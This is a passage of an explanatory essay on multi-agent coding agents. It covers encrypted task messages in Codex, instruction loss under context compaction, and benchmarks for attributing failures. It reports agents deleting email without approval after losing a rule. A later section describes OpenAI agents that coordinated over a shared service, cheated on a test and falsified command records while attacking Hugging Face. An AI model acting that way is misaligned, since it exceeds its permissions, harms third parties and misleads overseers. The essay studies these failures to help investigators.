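*Codex Is Still Open Source* lists message integrity among its guesses. The worry would be that something on the operator's machine changes a task after the parent writes it and before the child reads it. This is plausible in a system whose agents can edit files. If a child or a malicious program could rewrite the saved session, it could replace "not referenced anywhere" with "not referenced in the templates", and the server could not detect the change. Someone without OpenAI's key would find it much harder to forge an encrypted task.

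But OpenAI could protect a task against changes and still leave it readable. The server could attach a cryptographic signature, a short code computed from the exact text with a secret key. If anyone altered even one word, the code would no longer match, and the server could reject the message. Software distributors sign programs that everyone can read. So integrity would be a reason to sign the task, but OpenAI would need another reason to hide it.

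Encrypting one field would also leave most of the child's prompt open to tampering, because the client assembles most of that prompt, including the project's standing instructions and the results of earlier tool calls. An attacker who controls the client could leave the task unchanged and add a misleading instruction elsewhere in the prompt.

A readable copy wouldn't weaken the protection of the running system, as long as the child kept reading the protected version. Someone who altered the copy would mislead the operator and create a problem for the investigation, but they wouldn't mislead the child.

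### Is it a matter of using one format?

The same essay mentions the possibility that OpenAI wanted Codex to work the same way as its hosted service. Some evidence supports this. Codex and the hosted mode use the same names for their main actions, have the same `fork_turns` setting, and encrypt the same part of a call. One message format is also easier to maintain than two. If OpenAI wanted the two to match, that would also explain why it changed V2 but not the older V1.

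However, a common format doesn't require encryption. The task field in OpenAI's managed agent service can hold either plain text or ciphertext, and Codex's own record still has an empty field for readable content. OpenAI could have kept a single format and filled in that field without changing how the agents communicate. So this explanation may well be right about why the encryption reached Codex in June, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI wanted encryption in the format.

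### Is it meant to keep the text from customers?

The remaining explanations assume that OpenAI wants to keep the task messages secret from others, including the operator. One possible reason is that the messages reveal how OpenAI gets a model to split up a job and instruct other agents. Companies that build products on language models often regard their prompts as trade secrets because a competitor could copy them quickly.

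The encryption hides the text that the model composes for each job. A wish to protect fixed prompts doesn't explain the encryption well, because OpenAI prints the standing instructions for the root and child agents in its public guide, and the source code of the Codex client is also public. If there is a secret worth protecting, it is the model's skill at delegating, which a customer could study by collecting thousands of its task messages.

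Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A company that can't match a rival's research can sometimes get closer to its results this way. The Decoder notes that observers suspected the Chinese company Zhipu AI of having distilled its GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. It also calls messages between agents valuable training data.

To train a good parent agent this way, a rival would want many examples of situations paired with the delegations a strong model chose. The log shows the situations, since the parent's requests and tool results are in plain text. Encryption hides the delegations, which the rival's model would have to learn. If OpenAI trains its models to delegate by rewarding whole teams of agents for good results, the wording of the tasks would be one product of that expensive training.

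Several other facts support this explanation. OpenAI already withholds raw reasoning, which is useful to rivals for similar reasons. In Codex, OpenAI forced encryption for the two larger GPT-5.6 models but left the smallest model's task messages readable, as it might if it cared most about protecting its best models. In the hosted mode with storage on, the client doesn't technically need the text, but OpenAI still sends it in a form that only OpenAI can read.

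Some facts fit this explanation less well. If The Decoder is right, OpenAI made GPT-5.5's tasks readable again, even though it was one of the models that Zhipu AI allegedly copied. Perhaps OpenAI no longer thought GPT-5.5 worth protecting once GPT-5.6 was out. Luna's exemption in Codex doesn't seem to extend to the hosted mode, so the pattern by model size may be an accident of how OpenAI introduced V2. A rival can also still learn a good deal from the child's commands, file changes and final answer, which remain in plain text. And if a developer defines their own delegation tool, the model writes the task as an ordinary function call that the client can read. These messages would come from the same model, though they might be worse than the ones it writes for OpenAI's built-in tool.

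These objections weaken the explanation but don't refute it, because even partial protection against distillation is worth having. Imperfect encryption can be worthwhile for the same reason. Researchers reported in August 2026 that encrypted reasoning could be recovered, which suggests that ciphertext on a customer's machine isn't perfectly secure, although the finding may not apply to task messages.

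The explanation that fits best overall is that OpenAI encrypts the task message to keep it secret from customers. A readable copy would defeat that purpose, because a rival could sign up as a customer, run Codex on thousands of jobs and collect the copies from its own disk. If this is OpenAI's reason, the company would have to give up that secrecy to adopt Remizov's proposal. The technical obstacle can't be large, since Vaughan reports that a community version of Codex already saves the readable text beside the encrypted message.

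The precedent of hidden reasoning doesn't settle whether OpenAI should encrypt task messages. *Codex Is Still Open Source* sensibly distinguishes the two, because reasoning stays within one model, while a task message sets another agent to work, in Codex's case on the operator's own files. An employer can accept not knowing everything a manager thinks and still expect to see the orders the manager gives staff. The stronger OpenAI's commercial reason for secrecy is, the less likely this argument is to persuade it to make task messages public.

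A narrower arrangement might be acceptable to both sides. OpenAI already lets administrators impose Codex settings that individual users can't override. It could also let administrators turn on readable task logs if their organisation's contract forbids training competing models on the text. OpenAI would then have to rely on the contract, rather than the encryption key, to prevent that training.

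## What compaction does to the task and to its record

Compaction is routine in jobs that run for several hours. It can remove words of a task message from the child agent's context, whereas encryption hides the message only from the operator.

### How compaction works

Programs differ in the details, but most go through the same steps:

1. After each turn, the program compares the length of the conversation with a threshold.
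2. When the conversation reaches the threshold, the program selects what to replace, either the whole history or everything except the latest turns.
3. A model or a fixed rule produces a shorter substitute.
4. The agent continues from its standing instructions, the substitute and whatever the program left in place.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define compaction formally in *Lost in Context Compaction*. Let H be the conversation so far, ℓ(H) its length in tokens, L the model's context limit and α a fraction chosen in advance. When ℓ(H) ≥ αL, the system replaces H with C(H), the output of a compactor C. With a limit of 128,000 tokens and α = 0.8, this happens at 102,400 tokens. From then on, the agent can use information from H only if C(H) includes it or the agent can look it up again.

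Compaction usually produces a readable summary. The client prompts the model to summarise its work, discards the conversation and starts a new context with the summary and an instruction to continue. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) reports that coding agents usually compact when the context window is 90–95% full. If the client saves the summary, the operator can read exactly what the agent continued from.

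A milder method deletes only old tool results. Salle and colleagues built a version for OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. It keeps about 40,000 tokens of recent results and replaces each older result with a short placeholder, leaving the tool's name and arguments in place. The task message survives because it isn't a tool result. According to Salle and colleagues, Lindenbauer and colleagues found in 2025 that masking old results solved as many programming tasks as summarising did, and cost less. But clearing results frees limited space. Salle and colleagues combined it with summaries, so a long enough job would still put the task message at risk.

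### OpenAI's opaque item

OpenAI's API returns a third kind of substitute, an encrypted compaction item. According to OpenAI, it carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" and is "not intended to be human-interpretable". It can also contain definitions of tools a developer added during the conversation. The server can compact the context in the middle of a response and then continue, so a child's context may change between two commands in the same turn.

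OpenAI's descriptions leave it unclear whether a task would survive compaction word for word. *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes older documentation for the separate compaction endpoint. According to that documentation, all user messages stayed verbatim, and one encrypted item replaced the assistant's messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning. The sample output in OpenAI's API reference also shows a user's request in plain text beside the encrypted item. The current guide, however, states only that the new window can include some retained items.

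If the older rule still holds, compaction preserves the operator's request to the root agent but may not preserve the root's own copy of the shop task, because that copy is an argument in a tool call. The child receives its task as a message from another agent, a type the older description doesn't mention. The rule also describes an endpoint that the hosted multi-agent mode doesn't support. So nothing in these documents guarantees that the shop child keeps the exact wording of its test.

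Some developers speculate that the item is a set of numerical vectors rather than text, closer to the form in which a model processes language internally. The older documentation does say that the item preserves the model's "latent understanding", but the current guide also calls the model's output a "summary", which sounds more like text. The difference would matter in an investigation, because OpenAI could in principle decrypt text and show the operator what the child still had, whereas decrypting vectors wouldn't produce a sentence that anyone could read.

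| Method | What the agent gets instead | Can the operator read it? | What happens to the task message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable summary | A text written by a model | Yes, if the client saves it | Survives only as far as the summary repeats it |
| OpenAI's compaction item | An encrypted item, possibly with some retained messages | No | Undocumented for a child agent |
| Clearing old tool results | Placeholders | Yes | Stays in place |

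### Losing the instruction and losing the record

Compaction changes what the agent reads next. It may also change what the operator can read later, depending on whether the client keeps the old conversation on disk after the agent stops using it.

If the file survives, the operator has the task but may draw the wrong conclusion from it. Compaction may have removed the correct test from the shop child's context before the deletions (explanation C). The transcript still shows the test at the top and the deletions further down, so the child appears to have ignored its instructions (explanation B). To tell these explanations apart, the operator needs both the original task and the text that replaced it in the child's context.

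Conversely, a child may keep its full task while the client discards the only copy the operator could have read. The child's work doesn't suffer, so no one has a reason to notice the loss until something else goes wrong.

Claude Code's transcript file probably keeps the text from before a compaction until the 30-day deletion, but the evidence is indirect. Salle and colleagues studied real Claude Code sessions from a public dataset and could still extract what users had written before a compaction. However, the people who collected the dataset might have captured the sessions by other means.

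It is less clear what happens to the record in Codex. Bolin explains that Codex first compacted the conversation when the user typed `/compact`, and now does so automatically when it exceeds `auto_compact_limit`. The compacted list replaces the list of items that Codex sends to the model, but he doesn't say what happens to the session file. Compaction doesn't require erasing lines already written to that file, so they may well remain, but in recent versions the task in those lines would be ciphertext.

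In the hosted mode, the developer's own program decides what history to keep. OpenAI advises that a client that resends its history can drop everything before the latest compaction item to make requests smaller and faster. A developer who does this without keeping a separate log loses the readable commands and answers along with the encrypted task.

An operator can check any of these tools in a few minutes by putting an unusual phrase in a throwaway session, forcing a compaction, and searching the session files for the phrase.

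### Parent and child can hold different versions of one task

In OpenAI's multi-agent mode, compaction is on even if the developer didn't request it. OpenAI applies it to the root agent and to each child independently. The developer can change the threshold, but when each agent reaches it depends on how much text that agent produces.

Suppose the root tells the shop child to delete images "not referenced anywhere, including the database". The child reads hundreds of search results, fills its context window and compacts, while the root mostly waits and doesn't need to. If the root then asks whether all the images passed the test, it is referring to the test in its original message, but the child answers based on whatever its compaction item has preserved. The child's "yes" can be true of the preserved version but not the original, and the root has no reason to doubt it.

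The root may also compact after a long conversation with the operator, while a newly started child still has its full task. If the root then sends a follow-up such as "carry on with the other unused images, checking the templates", this replaces the better wording that the child still had. If the root starts another child after compacting and passes on all of its turns, that child presumably receives the shortened history. Two children with the same `fork_turns` setting could then start with different accounts of what the operator wanted.

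The operator can't compare these versions, because the task message and the compaction items all arrive as ciphertext.

### Where the words could drop out

This example uses invented but realistic numbers to show how the loss might happen in the shop. The child starts with 9,900 tokens of standing instructions and tool descriptions, plus a 100-token task message containing the words "including the database". The shop has 900 images, and the child uses about 400 tokens per image to search the templates and the database. The threshold is 200,000 tokens, the figure in OpenAI's sample code.

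| Moment | Tokens in the child's context | The test in the child's context |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10,000 | Not referenced anywhere, including the database |
| After 475 images | 200,000 | The same |
| Just after compaction | 11,400 | Unused |
| After all 900 images | 96,400 | Unused |

When the conversation reaches 200,000 tokens, the client replaces it with a 1,500-token summary, which might contain this passage: "Task: remove unused images from the shop. 475 of 900 checked. Search for each remaining file name and delete the image if nothing refers to it." Every statement in the passage is true. The missing phrase was only about three of the 200,000 tokens, and the child can keep working from the summary without it.

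The child now searches only the templates, which takes 200 tokens per image, and deletes 40 photographs that the database still uses. It handled the first 475 images correctly. If the client had cleared old tool results instead, the child's context would still have contained the task message and its earlier database queries, though not the output of those queries.

The words could also survive the first compaction and disappear in the second, when the model summarises its own summary. If the root compacts before it delegates, they could be lost before the child starts.

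### How often instructions disappear

Salle and colleagues measured how many rules compaction drops in ProgramBench, a test in which an agent has to rebuild an existing program from scratch. The opening message contains three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The summarising prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but the first summary left out an average of 0.92 rules across three models, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Once a summary drops a rule, nothing restores it. The loss differed greatly between models, with Claude Opus 4.6 dropping 0.51 rules per compaction and GPT-5.3-Codex dropping 2.73.

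The same researchers extracted 269 constraints from 44 real Claude Code sessions, all given by users before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost only 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. In the shop task, "Remove unused images" similarly describes the result, while "including the database" describes how to check.

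The researchers' explanation is that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without a constraint, though not correctly. An agent can also recover much of what it is building from the files it has written, whereas a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. The loss of a constraint is therefore hard to notice. Two models with windows of about a million tokens scored roughly the same on the benchmarks whether they compacted at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000.

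Wang and colleagues found much heavier losses. They inserted constraints into conversations of about 100,000 tokens, and the compactors they tested kept 17% of them on average. This figure is probably too pessimistic for a delegated task, because the constraints had nothing to do with the surrounding text, and one set of conversations consisted of about 128 separate chats joined together. But even with constraints that occurred naturally in programming tasks, no compactor kept more than 28.6%. Most compactors also did better with constraints near the end of the conversation, so a child's task message is poorly placed because it comes at the beginning.

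### Whether the agent then does the wrong thing

Losing an instruction does harm only if the agent misbehaves without it. To measure how often that happens, Wang and colleagues gave an agent an inbox to review and told it to suggest deletions but delete nothing without the user's approval. They ran 100 sessions, compacted each one at 100,000 tokens and then prompted the agent to continue without authorising any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any session, but in 30 of the 100 it deleted email without approval after compaction.

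The summary omitted the constraint in 75 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted email in 28 of those 75 (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions where the constraint survived (8%). Losing the constraint made deletion more likely, though most agents that lost it still deleted nothing.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents followed company rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders or a limit on spending. Each agent read a rule, did some routine work and then received a request that would break it. With the full conversation in view, none of the seven models broke a rule. After one compaction, they broke the rule in 30% of episodes, compared with 47% when they had never seen it. In a separate test with one model, Chen removed the rule from a summary by hand, and violations rose to 60%. Restoring the rule brought violations down to zero, which is good evidence that they were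 caused by the missing rule rather than the length of the conversation.

Chen deliberately made the summaries very short, however, and the effect shrinks when they can be longer. Agents broke the rule in 28% of episodes when the summary was limited to 15 words, and in 7% when the limit was 300. The model that wrote the summary also mattered more than the model that acted on it, so an operator who replaces the child's model but keeps a poor summariser may see little improvement.

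None of these experiments reproduces the shop case exactly. They tested single agents, and Salle and colleagues leave child agents to future work. GPT-5.3-Codex's poor result came from OpenCode's written summaries, so it doesn't measure OpenAI's encrypted item. Outsiders can't read that item to see whether a rule is missing, but researchers could test whether an agent obeys the rule after compaction.

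### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, reported that OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people can connect to their own accounts, had deleted email from her inbox without permission. Willison reproduces her instruction on his weblog: "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to." Yue said that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost the instruction in the process.

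This explanation is plausible. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, and Wang and colleagues modelled their experiment on the incident. But some details don't fully fit the explanation.

Yue told the agent to stop several times while it was deleting. Willison's description of her screenshots has "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, with the agent still running commands. Losing an earlier instruction can't explain why these new ones had no effect, although the agent may not have received them until it finished its current turn. Yue also had doubts. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but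 told a commenter that she might have missed one.

When she later asked whether the agent remembered her rule, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This is weak evidence against compaction, because her question had just repeated the rule.

The public accounts rest on Yue's posts and screenshots, so the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* uses the word "reportedly". There is little reason to doubt that the agent acted without approval. Compaction is a likely cause, but confirming that would require the summary the agent continued from.

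### Keeping the task out of compaction's reach

The most direct remedy is to put the essential words where compaction doesn't replace them. Chen placed the same rule in different parts of the context. Compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, which the program preserved. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when it was in a user's instruction and by 45 when it was in a memory entry.

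Whether a rule in a memory file survives compaction probably depends on when the program loads the file. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* recommends OpenClaw's MEMORY.md file because its contents effectively survive compaction, which may seem to contradict the result for memory entries. If the program loads the file again after compaction, the rule comes back, but if it read the file only once at the start, compaction can drop the rule like any other old passage in the conversation.

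Pinning automates the reloading by inserting a fixed text after every compaction. Chen used about 47 tokens to pin the rules and recorded no violations in 189 episodes, though he acknowledges that simple pinning still fails in some harder tests. Wang and colleagues also automated the choice of text. A small model read each user message, listed the constraints and added the list to the summary. This preserved over 90% of the constraints.

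That method can't protect a delegated task as it stands, because it reads only the user's messages and a child agent gets its task from its parent. A client could extend the method to task messages, but in recent versions of Codex those messages are encrypted. The operator can still pin the criteria from the original request, without knowing how the parent worded them.

In the hosted mode, a tool's description is a convenient place for such a criterion, because the developer's program supplies the description to every agent in the tree. A delete tool's description could be "Use only for images that neither the templates nor the database refers to". A child would then have the criterion in its context whenever it considered a deletion, even if its task message had disappeared. The description would also help if the parent had left the database out of the task.

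Repeating the instruction after compaction only partly solves the problem. When Wang and colleagues restated the constraint in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 to 13. In one of their examples, the summary had turned a request for suggestions into a job of deleting spam, a goal that would conflict with a restated rule.

Keeping the task in a file that the child rereads also gives the operator a record, but the child has to open the file. Salle and colleagues saved the whole conversation to disk before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. This didn't improve benchmark scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on one benchmark fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. They didn't measure whether it preserved the rules. A short file with only the task would be easier to use than a complete history, but the instruction to reread it also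 has to be kept where compaction won't remove it, such as in the child's standing instructions.

Operators can also avoid compaction by making the jobs smaller. In the shop, if three children were given 300 images each, each child would finish at about 130,000 tokens, well below the 200,000 threshold. The parent would then have to write three task messages, and all three would need to mention the database. Lowering the threshold isn't a substitute for smaller jobs. Wang and colleagues found that constraints survive better in shorter conversations, but a lower threshold means more compactions, and each could lose something.

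## How far complete logs settle which agent was at fault

With complete logs, the operator of the image clean-up could read the parent's message to the shop child, every follow-up, and whatever text the child still had in its context when it deleted the 40 photographs. The operator could then probably choose between explanations A, B and C in a few minutes, because the job is short and the damage is obvious. In longer runs, even experts with the full record sometimes disagree about which agent was at fault, and automated methods often pick the wrong one.

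### The earliest mistake that mattered

Failure attribution means deciding which agent, and which step, caused a multi-agent run to fail. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define it through a thought experiment. Take a failed run τ in which exactly one agent acts at each step. Pick a mistake that agent i made at step t, replace it with a correct action, keep everything before it, and let the later steps change accordingly. Call the new run τ(i,t), and let Z be 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds. The mistake is a decisive error if

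Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0

An error is decisive if correcting it would have made the failed run succeed. If a run contains several such errors, the earliest one counts as the cause.

In A, the decisive error is the parent's message, because a child given the right test would have checked the database. In B, it is the child's decision to search only the templates. The definition fits C badly. Compaction removed the crucial words, but the compactor isn't one of the agents that take turns, so the blame falls on the child's first careless search after compaction, as in B, even though the repair is different. The definition also excludes the operator, whose request never explained "unused".

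It also gives an odd answer when two agents share the fault. Suppose the parent wrote the wrong test, and the child would have searched only the templates even if it had received the right one. Zhang and colleagues let the later actions be "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If that means the child now does its part properly, correcting the parent's message saves the photographs, and the parent takes all the blame. If the child instead behaves as it would have, correcting the message doesn't save them, and the child is blamed even though it did what it was told. Even a complete log can't show how the child would have handled the right test, because the child never received it.

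Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable, and they take the agents' roles into account. If a later agent had the job of catching a mistake and missed it, they blame that agent, because the run could still have recovered until then. Suppose the operator adds a reviewer who must approve every list of deletions, and the reviewer approves deleting the 40 photographs. Under B, the shop child is still at fault by Zhang and colleagues' definition, but the reviewer is at fault by Chen and colleagues'. Two investigators using different definitions could therefore read the same log correctly and name different agents.

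An operator deciding what to repair can find more than one agent at fault. In the reviewer example, both the child and the reviewer need fixing. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for one failure because its causes can interact. Most benchmarks, however, require a single agent and a single step as the answer.

### How often a judge finds the right agent

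Zhang and colleagues built the first of these benchmarks, Who&When, from 184 logs of failed runs. The tasks were questions that required research on the web or in files. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), 126 of the logs come from agent teams that a program assembled, one team per task. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system in which a lead agent directs several specialists.

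Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. This took them 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per log. Each expert was unsure about 15–30% of their own labels, and the three settled those cases by discussion.

Zhang and colleagues then had a language model, GPT-4o, look for the same answers in three ways: reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step and stopping at the first mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. The table gives the results when the model wasn't given the correct answer to the original question, with two results from August 2026 for comparison.

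| Method | Agent, automatic teams | Step, automatic teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once, GPT-4o | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step, GPT-4o | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Repeated halving, GPT-4o | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |
| Step by step, Claude Opus 5 | 54.4% | 42.4% | 58.6% | 25.9% |
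| Adaptive Influence Graphs, Claude Opus 5 | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

In 2025 a judge named the right agent about half the time, but on the automatic teams' logs it found the decisive step less often than random guessing would. Results were worse on longer logs, and in Magentic-One logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

The last two rows come from *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which set a new record for finding the faulty step in the automatic teams' logs. Much of the progress seems to come from better models. With the step-by-step method, Claude Opus 5 found 42% of those steps and GPT-4o found 15%, though the two papers may have set up the test differently. The new method added another 13 percentage points. On the Magentic-One logs, it beat step-by-step reading by two logs out of 58.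 *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* describes CHIEF, a method that identifies the right agent in those logs more often (72.4%).

Random guessing scores well on the automatic teams' logs because they have at most ten steps. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies the position of the labelled step as the main confounding factor. If mistakes tend to come early, a method can score well by guessing early steps without understanding the log. In one set of step-by-step results in *DeFA* (2026), the predicted step was exactly right in 27% of Who&When logs and within three steps of the right one in 61%, but in a ten-step log that range can cover most of the run.

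The GPT-4o judges were often wrong about individual Magentic-One logs, but all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures overall. These methods would help an operator with many failed runs decide which agent to improve first, but not determine which agent was responsible for a single incident, such as the 40 photographs.

Researchers can avoid some of the argument over labels by causing the failures themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs. Its makers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, so they knew in advance which agent was at fault. *DeFA* notes that some of the runs still have more than one acceptable answer. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs because methods now solve nearly all of them, which suggests that most of the remaining difficulty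 comes from having several agents. An inserted error may also be easier to spot than a natural one, and *BLADE* (2026) had to remove data that revealed the location of the inserted error.

### What a judge loses without the agents' inputs

Who&When's logs are incomplete because they contain what each agent wrote, but not the prompt and conversation history it received. Chen and colleagues concluded that this missing input makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the 184 cases.

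TraceElephant is a set of 220 failed runs that includes the full input to every step. Experts who labelled these runs independently still disagreed in some cases. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance), was 0.72 on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on which step.

Chen and colleagues then withheld parts of the record from an AI judge that knew the correct answer to each task and could look up individual steps.

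| What the judge could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Everything except the metadata (the original task, the agents' configuration and the system's design) | 57% | 23% |
| Everything except the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Only the agents' outputs | 54% | 17% |

Without the inputs, the judge lost more than a third of its accuracy at finding the faulty step, probably because it needs them to tell whether an agent ignored a fact or never received it. In the shop example, that determines whether B or A was at fault. The paper's headline figure of 76% is the relative gain from the bottom row to the top.

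This is the closest published measurement of how much encrypted task messages hinder an investigator, but it is indirect. Chen and colleagues removed every input, including standing instructions and conversation history, much of which a Codex operator can still read. But they left the agents' outputs in place, and a parent's instruction to a child is one of the parent's outputs, so the judge may still have found it there. Codex stores that instruction as ciphertext in both agents' records. No published experiment appears to have hidden only the task messages, so the effect of losing them remains unmeasured.

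Bad assignments may be especially hard to trace. In Magentic-One, the judge found only 8% of the decisive steps in the first third of a run, but 52% of those in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early mistake, such as giving an agent the wrong subtask, may not show until something fails much later. Explanation A involves such a mistake, because the parent would have written the wrong test before the child searched for any images.

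### How many failures start with the assignment

How much the missing messages matter also depends on how often the fault lies in what one agent told another. The usual source for this frequency is MAST, a classification of 14 types of failure from Cemri and colleagues' *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives MAST's breakdown of failures as 41.8% specification issues, 36.9% misalignment between agents and 21.3% verification issues, based on more than 200 runs. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a larger MAST dataset of over 1,600 runs, so the percentages may depend on the version of the dataset.

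The first figure covers much more than failures that begin with a badly written task. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to its own agents' runs and listed the types of failure separately. The specification group includes agents that disobey a clear task (11.8%), repeat steps already done (15.7%) or lose the conversation's history (2.8%). In the shop, disobeying a clear task would be explanation B, and losing the history would be close to C.

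An operator can spot repeated steps from the commands alone, but to detect disobedience, the operator has to compare what the child did with what it was told. The same applies when an agent should have asked for clarification and didn't, which MAST classifies as misalignment (6.8% in those runs). So MAST supports the view that hidden messages would obstruct the diagnosis of many failures, but none of its figures measure how many.

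TraceElephant's labels are more relevant to this question because they identify the responsible agent. Planning and coordinating agents caused 18–29% of the failures, depending on the system. About half came from agents that acted on the outside world, for example by browsing the web or editing code. An operator who knows nothing else about a failure therefore has slightly more reason to suspect the child than the parent, though none of these systems was built for jobs like the image clean-up.

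### Reconstructing 70,000 messages at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

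OpenAI was both operator and provider, so unlike the Codex operator, it didn't hold messages that only another company could decrypt. It also let outsiders investigate. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they could establish in six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their text.

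The investigators had about 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most were fragments of files, and around 63,000 were individual messages. They also had some 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, which Codex operators get only as ciphertext. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and none gave the time of individual actions, so the investigators estimated those times from moments when an agent looked up the time. Where they could test the method, the typical error was about 12 seconds and the worst was about nine hours.

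The choice of transcripts greatly affected how much of the attack the investigators could see. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. These contained only about 30% of the agent activity related to the attack. For the investigators' third visit, OpenAI searched for every transcript that mentioned the board's address. To check this larger set, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and found the exact command that had posted each one in 93 cases. An operator who opens only the transcript of the child agent that did the damage is repeating the approach of OpenAI's first search, and may miss the agent that gave the instruction.

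Three people couldn't read all this, so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol search it and write summaries. These agents produced well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The summarizing agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. About 5% of the agents in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that the summarizing agents had misled them.

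### Who asked whom

OpenAI's instructions were fairly clear. It gave nearly all the agents ExploitGym tasks and told them to solve these only in the intended way. All later requests came from other agents.

Wijk and colleagues could follow some of these chains in detail. An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 posted the first message on the main board. About ten hours later it passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a larger budget. This successor sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with the successor. The investigators estimate that the successor sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, but warn that this figure compares counts made in different ways.

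The messages alone would not have been enough to identify the agents. The investigators first took "PHASEONE" for a project stage and learned it was an agent's name only on their third visit, when they had the fuller set of transcripts. They had also doubted whether each name belonged to a single agent. They traced messages back to the commands that posted them and found that it usually did, although at least one agent accidentally posted under another's name.

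Some links remained uncertain. One important early step in the attack began with a request that PHASEONE10841 posted to the whole board, and the agent 38148c carried it out. Wijk and colleagues think that 38148c probably got the job from a third agent, MARB051, because 38148c's reasoning mentioned having to report to "MARB". They couldn't check this because they had already left OpenAI's offices when they wrote the passage. In another case, they pieced together a message from two fragments but couldn't confirm that the agent under pressure had done what the message demanded.

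The transcripts had gaps and false entries. Restarts had erased some of the agents' activity, and one agent found messages on the board that it didn't remember sending. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of what happened when they ran a command. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of this kind, but they couldn't rule out subtler cases.

Even a perfect record of assignments would explain only part of the attack. An analysis agent tagged 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour with one or more motives each. It found a direct assignment or an agreed division of labour in 25 cases, and an interest in how the test would be scored in 97. The tags suggest that most of the agents joined without anyone telling them to, but the investigators didn't have time to check them.

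It is also hard to find a decisive error in Zhang and colleagues' sense. The first message on the main board is an obvious candidate, but other agents had started a smaller board about five hours earlier, so the attack might have happened without that message. Wijk and colleagues also point to conditions that no agent had created. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs could not be solved in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and they could find one another because OpenAI had given them all access to the same service.

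## Working out a hidden task from the evidence that remains

An operator who can't read the parent agent's message to the shop child agent can still work out which message would best explain what the child did. This gives the message's probable meaning rather than its exact words, which is often enough to choose a repair.

### Copy everything before restoring the photographs

Restoring the 40 photographs and then asking the agent what went wrong, as most operators would, can damage the evidence at either step. Restoring the files changes the folder the child agent worked in, and a new question adds text to the session and may trigger another compaction.

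The operator should start by copying the session files of every agent in the run, not only the shop child's. Shi notes that Codex can archive or delete a child's thread along with its parent's, so removing the root session may also remove the shop child's record. The copy should include the ciphertext, which the provider may need to recover the message and the client needs to resume the session.

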